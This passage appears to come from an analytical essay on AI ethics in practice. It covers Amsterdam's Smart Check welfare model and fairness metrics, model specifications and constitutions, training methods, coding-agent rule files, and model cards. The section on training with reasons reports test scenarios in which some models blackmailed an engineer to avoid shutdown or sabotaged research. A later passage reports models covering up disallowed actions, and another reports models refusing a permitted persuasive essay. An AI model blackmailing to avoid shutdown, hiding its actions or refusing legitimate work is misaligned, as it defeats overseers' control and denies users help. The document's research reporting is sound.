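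If the model wrongly flagged only 137 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and still correctly flagged 354, the false positive shares would be equal. But the non-Dutch false discovery rate would be 137 divided by 491, or about 27.9%, and the gap between the groups on that measure would grow from about 6 percentage points to almost 12. Someone who thinks a flag should be equally likely to be wrong for either group would call the new model less fair.

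The false positive rates would still differ too. Lighthouse's figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not need investigating. With equal shares, the same number of wrongful flags falls on a smaller group of non-Dutch people with sound applications, so each of them runs a higher risk. (The other side of these percentages, 47% and 60% of applications worth investigating, is far above what caseworkers normally flagged, so the figures may describe ordinary applicants poorly.)

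This conflict follows from arithmetic. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of its applications that are sound. If that proportion differs between two groups, they cannot have both equal shares and equal rates unless the model wrongly flags nobody. The share also equals the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so equalising those two makes the shares equal and the false positive rates unequal. Mathematicians have proved several *impossibility theorems* of this kind, which show that some sets of fairness measures cannot all be equal when the groups' base rates, here the proportions of applications worth investigating, are different.

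The theorems rule out equality between the groups on every measure at once, but a better model can still bring them closer together on each one. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". To see how all the gaps can shrink, suppose the model makes the change in the table and also correctly flags 300 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, up from 209. The Dutch flag rate rises to 43.7% and the false discovery rate falls to about 31.4%. The gaps between the groups are then smaller than in the first model on all four measures, though such a model may be difficult to build.

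The published analysis also switches between the false positive share and the false positive rate, which changes how bad the first model looks. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when measured by share, and about 70% more likely when measured by rate.

### The city's choice and the first correction

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little to the overall effect on vulnerable groups. This argument is sensible, but so is the argument for the false positive rate, which focuses on people who have done nothing wrong. A general commitment to fairness does not favour either measure, and another team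 could easily have chosen differently in good faith.

The city then tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Human experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the chosen measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

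The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, Lighthouse found the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications not worth investigating. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application, so the model was less likely to learn that link through indirect clues.

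The correction worked by the city's measure. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. But Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The team had not tried to correct for gender, so men remained more likely to be wrongly flagged. The disadvantage for full-time parents increased, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children. The city had to choose which groups to compare as well as which measure to use, and its principles were little help with either choice.

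Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, argued that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. If the team fixed that, the model might discriminate against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic leaves fewer cases to test, which makes such biases harder to find.

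### The 2023 pilot

The city then tried the corrected model on new applications, probably starting in April 2023. Both of the city's accounts give an April start, but its Algorithm Register entry gives July as the end and its account on openresearch.amsterdam gives August. Lighthouse dates the trial from June to August.

Smart Check assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or about 26%. Its bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

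Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low because the model had learned from data in which suspicious cases were unusually common. That would explain why it flagged too many people, but not why it flagged different people. Staff may have judged the groups differently when deciding which flags were wrong, in which case the bias test would partly measure differences in their judgment.

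Chance could also explain some of the difference. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Lighthouse describes the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as substantial, so chance may not fully explain that gap.

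The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. Lighthouse found that it mainly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than the old process at finding applications with real problems. In its final evaluation, the city concluded that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison. This makes the city's more favourable conclusion difficult to check, and the omission is odd because the project had carefully tested its caseworkers earlier.

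In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project. (Lighthouse Reports' overview of its investigation, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, places this in the autumn of 2024, which looks like a mistake.) The council examined the evaluation early in 2024, held a technical session on how the model worked, and accepted his decision in April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

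### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam had taken far less care. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank every welfare recipient in the city, and each year it referred roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores for investigation. Lighthouse Reports found in an earlier investigation that the model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Parents, young people, women and people who spoke poor Dutch received higher scores. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection.

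Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script, but also said it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless staff ran some other test late in the model's life. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city had organised responsibility for the algorithm poorly and done too little to prevent bias, and that outsiders could not trace the ethical choices behind the algorithm.

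The two cities differed more in what their staff did than in their principles. Amsterdam's staff tested the model for bias before it affected anyone and again during the pilot, knowing the project would end if they could not remove the bias. Rotterdam used its model to select people for about four years before putting it on hold. Amsterdam's approach cost money and produced no usable system, but it exposed far fewer people to a flawed one.

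Testing alone might not have ended the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, knew the results and wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Others on the team also thought the results were no reason to scrap it. But Groot Wassink had to defend the project in the council chamber, and later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot whose results showed enormous bias. He added that other parties would have been right to criticise him. This fits Bovens's point that people change course when they expect hard questions. The journalists' audit cannot have had the same effect because they did not publish it until June 2025, although the city knew during the pilot that they had its code.

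The council's part in the project was weaker at the start. Its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had originally planned to launch it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. According to *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Amsterdam's audit office similarly found in 2023 that the city's executive was not making the difficult political decisions about whether to use particular algorithms at all. IJmker also worried that the project's many protocols had hidden questions she thought could not be reduced to a checkbox, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

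### Whether to build such a system at all

Some critics would have opposed Smart Check whatever its test results. De Zwart said that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may legitimately judge people by what others with similar records have done. In early November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the system. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, including that the system does not consider protected characteristics such as gender.

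Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said its members had distrusted the project from the start. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare with their claims, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct. The critics also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Van der Vliet and other advocates cared more about rising living costs and the constant paperwork that recipients face, and de Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

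Their objection to profiling does not depend on any of the four fairness measures, so no adjustment to the model could have resolved it. But it is a weaker argument for going back to caseworkers, as the city did when it stopped the pilot, because the city's own tests had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the city's decision "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this.

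Çapkurt makes a related criticism of the city's reason for stopping. The alderman said that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty", but in Çapkurt's view nobody ever can. The useful questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to keep it low. A limit set in advance, such as the four-fifths rule in American employment law, would have given the city a standard for judging the pilot, and the city could have applied the same limit to its caseworkers.

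De Zwart's case for stopping holds up better against this criticism than the alderman's. De Zwart asked whether the benefits justified the risk, and the pilot had not shown that they did, because its gains in accuracy were disputed and its bias was unexplained. Some of the people who built Smart Check have since reached a similar view. Bodaar had wanted to limit investigations to people who really needed checking, but in March 2025 he said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He thought starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been unfortunate.

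Groot Wassink acknowledged in a letter to the council that the city could not prevent bias in handling applications because every person has biases. The letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, appears to date from mid-2024. In it, he announced a pilot that would add randomly chosen checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, which neither Smart Check's training data nor the caseworkers' selections could show reliably. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

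## Written principles for language models

Amsterdam's staff had to translate their principles into settings and tests themselves, because Smart Check could learn only from records of past investigations. Companies that make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can instead write down how a model should behave and use the text to train it. This method is a fairly direct answer to critics who complain that ethical principles never reach the product. But the text still has to be interpreted in particular cases, often by a language model.

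### What the documents contain

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a revision of the 2024 original, opens with three aims: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI concedes that these aims can conflict and gives the model a chain of command for handling such cases.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each rule or instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, so the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, the model should normally avoid abusive language, but it should roast a user who asks for it. OpenAI does not want the model to pursue the benefit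 of humanity on its own initiative. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for all its users.

OpenAI's Model Spec is much more specific than most ethical guidelines. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the spec if it first asks the user to defend the ethics of the business. OpenAI considers "be honest" a good value but an incomplete guide to decisions. It wants rules definite enough that one reader can write an answer and another can clearly tell whether it follows them. Defenders of ethical guidelines proposed a similar test for their own requirements.

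Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its written principles for the model a constitution. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), an interview with Anthropic's head of personality alignment, describes it as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values, character and ethical framework. *Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) has a licence that lets anyone use the text for any purpose, so a rival could train its own model on it.

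### From a principle to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a large collection of documents. They then adjust its behaviour in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The first method needs examples and the second needs scores, so the words "be honest" are of little direct use in either until a person or a model decides which answers are honest.

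*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) summarises three ways of training models to follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. The model then judges further answers against the principles, and its judgements supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Rule-based rewards break a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and combine the results into a score. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through the safety rules before it answers.

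Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a recent version of the process at Anthropic in enough detail to follow a principle from the page to the training data:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into short sections.
2. They generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
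3. Claude drafts the user's message.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it.
5. A model writes a first answer, under an added instruction to respond in line with the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The researchers then train a model on the finished conversations. Most of the interpretation happens when Claude writes the example. A general statement of values will not settle a particular copyright dispute, so Claude has to work out what the section implies and write the example to match. In medicine, much of this interpretation comes from committees and precedents.

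Human raters interpret principles too. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select training examples, it did worse than a language model simply told to screen out bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging what is appropriate when an AI system acts on its own. Zhang and colleagues also cite Maarten Buyl and others, who found that human and model raters both keep considerable discretion even with a detailed specification.

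### Training with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a failure that Anthropic had found by testing models in fictional scenarios. In these scenarios, the model works as an agent, using email and other tools without supervision, and can protect itself or its goal by acting unethically. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One wrote that blackmail was an ethical grey area, but went ahead because a shutdown would prevent it from serving its assigned goal.

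Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
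| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

The AI behaves well in every example behind the second and third rows, but the answers behind the third row explain the choice more fully, which made most of the difference. The result for the advice conversations is more surprising. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet they worked as well as the larger set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. (Kutasov and colleagues' introduction gives a rate of zero for the advice data, but their later figures imply about 1%.) After this training, the model responded to the planned shutdown by listing five options, rejecting blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepting the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

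Almost all the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites its answer while referring to the constitution. This suggests that the text matters, but the step also gives Claude a second attempt at the answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to ask for a rewrite without showing Claude the constitution.

In another experiment, the researchers used the constitution more directly, generating documents that discussed it and stories about AI systems that follow it. They trained a model on these in the same way as on ordinary text. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in the scenario, although the stories did not target blackmail. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but models that remembered its contents better also tended to behave better. However, models gave different answers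 when asked what Claude believes and when asked what "you" believe, so the training had not fully connected the character in the documents to the models' answers about themselves.

These results are much stronger than those of the McNamara experiment on human developers, but the two are hard to compare. The developers only glanced at a code of ethics, while the smallest of Anthropic's successful datasets contained three million tokens, or pieces of words. Years of professional education would be a closer human equivalent.

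The main doubt is whether the improvement extends to situations unlike the tests. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail scenario, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Training a model on something close to the test can therefore hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the advice data and the constitution documents. However, they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, and they warn that a good score on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

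Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods generalise much better than others, while Lindsey described what alignment training usually achieves. His account is probably the better guide to how far anyone can rely on a constitution today. Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the ethical reasons a model gives may be weaker evidence of how it reached its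 choice.

### Principles as instructions to coding agents

Users can also give a model principles after training, in its instructions. Programmers do this with coding agents, which write and change software with varying degrees of supervision. Projects often include configuration files for these agents, many of them written in plain prose, such as a page of rules for the whole project or a "skill" that explains how to do one task.

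Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects and looked for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. They found at least one in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Two language models classified the files. Checks against human judgements suggest that about 85% of the files the models selected were relevant and that they found about 89% of all relevant files, so the 39.4% figure is probably about right.

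Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files, followed by transparency, privacy and reliability. Fairness appeared in 5.6%, and the well-being of people, society and the environment in 0.6%. The researchers read a sample closely and found that programmers had turned the principles into concrete rules, such as asking a person before deleting anything or never weakening a test to make the software pass it. The criticism that principles are too abstract to act on does not apply to these files.

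But the rules cover only part of what the principles mean. In the accountability sample, 60% of files required a person to approve the agent's actions, but only 16% called for a person to review the results. The fairness rules were mostly about translating text and accommodating users with disabilities. None of the 93 fairness files mentioned discrimination or bias, which the Australian principle explicitly covers. Of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, six included an instruction to remove any sign of its involvement. Programmers wrote mainly about what affected their own work, and only about 20% of the sampled files mentioned the software's users or wider society.

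Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the rules. They also matched statements by content, so some of the files may reflect ordinary good engineering rather than ethical concern. Only 1.4% of the files with ethical content were of the more technical kinds, such as permission settings, some of which can block an action. The rest are prose instructions that work only if the agent follows them, and other text it reads can override them.

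The closest test of principles given as instructions had discouraging results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas. Putting a model's own ranking in its instructions did not reliably make its choices follow the ranking, and it made Claude models less consistent. Earlier research that they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A ranking of abstract values is much less specific than "ask before you delete", so the programmers' rules may well work better, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

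### Conflicts inside the text

A model that followed its specification perfectly would still have trouble if the specification contradicted itself. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, looked for contradictions by generating requests that set one value against another. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations. Three language models wrote a request for each pair, along with two variants in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. For example, one user has to address the company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios and kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

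Twelve models then answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and used this scale to score the models' answers. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and taking the larger figure. They counted 1.5 or more as high. Disagreement would be exactly 1.5 if six models strongly favoured a value and six were neutral. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

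To find out whether disagreement indicated faults in a specification, the researchers checked answers from the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each answer complied. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios chosen from | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
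|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that violations were 5 to 13 times more frequent where models disagreed. This counts only the cases in the last column, where all five OpenAI models failed together. The lower figure comes from comparing 5.1% with 1.1%. The higher one comes from a finer comparison, in which the rate rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. The researchers focus on joint failures because, if the text is clear, at least one of five very different answers should be acceptable. When all five fail, they suspect that the text is unclear.

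Researchers found a contradiction in the Model Spec between the instruction to "assume best intentions" and the safety rules. In some scenarios, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. A model that provides it may break a safety rule, while a model that refuses fails to assume best intentions. The chain of command does little to resolve this. Under it, safety comes first when a safety rule applies, but the Model Spec did not list these particular risks, so the model cannot tell whether a safety rule applies.

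The Model Spec also had gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed all the answers because the Model Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones. Where written principles leave a choice open, models from the same company tend to respond in similar ways. For example, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency.

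However, the text is not necessarily at fault when all the models fail. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion and includes a similar example about tobacco. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between this instruction and the requirement to be accurate, but the models may have been too cautious. Even when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one answer passed in about 95% of scenarios, so complying was usually possible. The scenarios were designed to cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

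The judges often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. When the researchers checked such disagreements, they found that most came from different readings of the text rather than mistakes. The results also depended heavily on the judging rule. If one judge's objection had been enough to flag an answer, all five models would have failed together in 49.4% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7%.

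### Holding a developer to its own text

Munn's criticism that principles are isolated from development does not apply to companies that train their models on them. Anthropic's experiments also provide evidence, at least on certain tests, for the kind of method that Mittelstadt found missing. Mittelstadt's point about value judgements holds up better, because writing 20,000 words of principles only changes where many of those judgements are made. OpenAI accepts this, arguing that a more intelligent model would not need fewer rules because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

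A published specification gives outsiders rules to test a model against, which Google's and Microsoft's short lists of values did not. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a transparency and accountability tool, and says it helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. Zhang and colleagues used it this way when they tested the models of OpenAI, a competitor, against it. OpenAI has since released a set of tests that covers as much of the document as possible, so others can check particular rules without writing their own tests.

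The document works best as a standard where it has a firm rule or a worked example. If a model lectures a user about tobacco, outsiders can point to the passage it violates. It is harder to show that an answer lacked an objective point of view, because three capable models disagree so often about what the text means. OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct, such as not optimising answers for revenue. Outsiders can't verify that from answers alone and would need access to the company's records or training methods.

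OpenAI also qualifies the standard in ways that make a breach hard to establish. It says the public version may leave out details and that its released models do not yet fully match the text. Training may lag behind a revision, teach the wrong thing by accident, miss unusual cases or carry over badly to new ones. These explanations are plausible, but together they could excuse almost any failure. They also make it harder to argue that OpenAI's public commitment creates legal liability, since the company openly says its products fall short.

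A company's published principles may not cover all of its models. A comment in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed review of an earlier revision of the spec, says admirable public rules would be "cold comfort" if the models a company uses internally follow different ones. Outsiders cannot test which rules internal models follow because they have no access to them.

In Bovens's terms, a specification supplies a standard but no forum to judge whether the company has met it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec, and the company says it has made many changes in response to public criticism, but its own staff approve the final text. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so it cannot blame a delay in training when a model still breaks a rule that has stood unchanged for a year. The company says it treats wrongly learned behaviour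 as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model or the Model Spec.

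## Datasheets and model cards

Datasheets and model cards record where a model's data came from, how its makers tested it and where it fails. They differ from a specification such as OpenAI's, which sets out how a model should behave. Researchers, many of them at Google and Microsoft, proposed both formats in 2018, and model cards have since become the usual way to document a model. Developers write them voluntarily, although the European Union now requires some companies to keep similar records.

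### What the records contain

Datasheets come from electronics. Manufacturers supply even a simple capacitor with a document giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small flaw in one part can upset a whole circuit. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in March 2018, proposed the same for the data that models learn from. It lists questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. The answers below are for an invented example, a dataset that a health charity collected to study missed appointments.

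| Group | A typical question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and why? | A health charity, to learn why patients miss appointments |
| Composition | What does each entry contain? | One of 40,000 appointments at three city clinics, with the patient's age, travel distance and need for an interpreter |
| Collection process | Did the people concerned consent? | Clinics put up a notice but did not ask for consent |
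| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change? | They counted cancellations on the day as missed appointments |
| Uses | What should nobody use it for? | Deciding whether to offer someone an appointment |
| Distribution | Who can obtain it, and on what terms? | Other clinics, under a licence that forbids resale |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors? | A named analyst, once a year until 2028 |

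Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

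A model card does the same job for a trained model in one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers report test results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. They illustrated why combinations matter with a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, brought against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired women and hired Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories. A model's average accuracy can similarly hide poor results for a particular group or combination of groups.

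Their template has nine sections. This card is for an invented model that the charity trained on its dataset.

| Section | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2, built by the charity's data team in 2026, with a contact address |
| Intended use | Choosing which patients to phone with a reminder; not for double-booking appointments |
| Factors | Age and need for an interpreter |
| Metrics | Proportion of missed appointments that the model predicts |
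| Evaluation data | 8,000 later appointments at the same clinics, of which patients missed 1,000 |
| Training data | The 40,000 appointments in the datasheet |
| Quantitative analyses | 70% overall; 45% for patients who need an interpreter; 9 out of 30 for those who are also over 70 |
| Ethical considerations | Staff may start to treat flagged patients as unreliable |
| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody has tested the model on rural patients |

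The 70% figure alone would badly mislead a clinic where many patients need an interpreter. Thirty cases are too few to measure a rate precisely, but a careful reader would know to run another test.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a model card for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The program's first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. They suggest that the developers might have found the problem earlier by producing a card with each release. The card also describes the training data as proprietary and gives only an outline of it, which shows how much the format lets a company withhold.

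### How a record could make someone answer

Writing a datasheet or model card may make its author notice a problem in time to fix it. A user who reads it may choose a different model or avoid a misuse. If something goes wrong later, the document can serve as evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies.

Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommend third-party audits. Still, even an inaccurate card can be evidence against its author. If the charity's model predicted only 40% of missed appointments at the same clinics, the charity would have to explain the 70% on its card.

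### Whether records make developers reflect

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The 23 participants, who included students and working engineers, received a task from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. About 89% showed people who appeared white, and 71% showed people who appeared male.

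Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd had written it to state openly that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to have them published. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes without knowing that the study was about ethics. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with direct ones about ethical or legal issues.

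Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. A gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The recordings make it more believable that the datasheet helped. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading it. Another participant had been joking that much of it was irrelevant, but said "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it.

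This is more encouraging than the result of McNamara and colleagues' experiment with the ACM code, perhaps because a datasheet describes the data an engineer is about to use instead of the general duties of a profession. But Boyd's participants read an unusually frank datasheet that someone else had written, so the experiment is stronger evidence that records inform users than that writing them makes authors reflect. The eight participants who had no datasheet and had not raised an issue before the interview all raised one during it, five of them only after being asked directly about ethics. Asking engineers about ethics during a project might therefore achieve much of the same effect with less effort.

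In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) asked eight participants to imagine developing a system for loan applications or university admissions and to fill in a model card for it. The participants reflected on ethical issues, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this reflection was due to the card. They may also have recorded only some of the issues they considered. If developers select in this way, a card could improve their thinking and still leave readers poorly informed. Companies have another reason to be selective because, as Gebru and colleagues warn, the contents of a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risks.

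### What users find on Hugging Face

Most research on real model cards uses Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site displays each model's description file under the label "Model Card", but when researchers examined the site in 2022, it did not check what the file contained.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a model card, which is about 43% (the paper gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts). Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in.

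| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had trained a model, which helps others to reproduce it. Far fewer described its limits or test results, which matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, about 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for use in production. These disclaimers partly protect the author. They can be fair warnings, but they can also resemble the software licence terms that Nissenbaum criticised.

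Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand and checked each against 22 yes-or-no questions. Eighteen of the questions were answered in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents mentioned uses to avoid, 35% discussed bias or ethics, and under 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue or measured it. Labelling every model's description on Hugging Face a model card had evidently done little to improve the descriptions, since they were on average about as informative as those of models elsewhere that didn't mention model cards.

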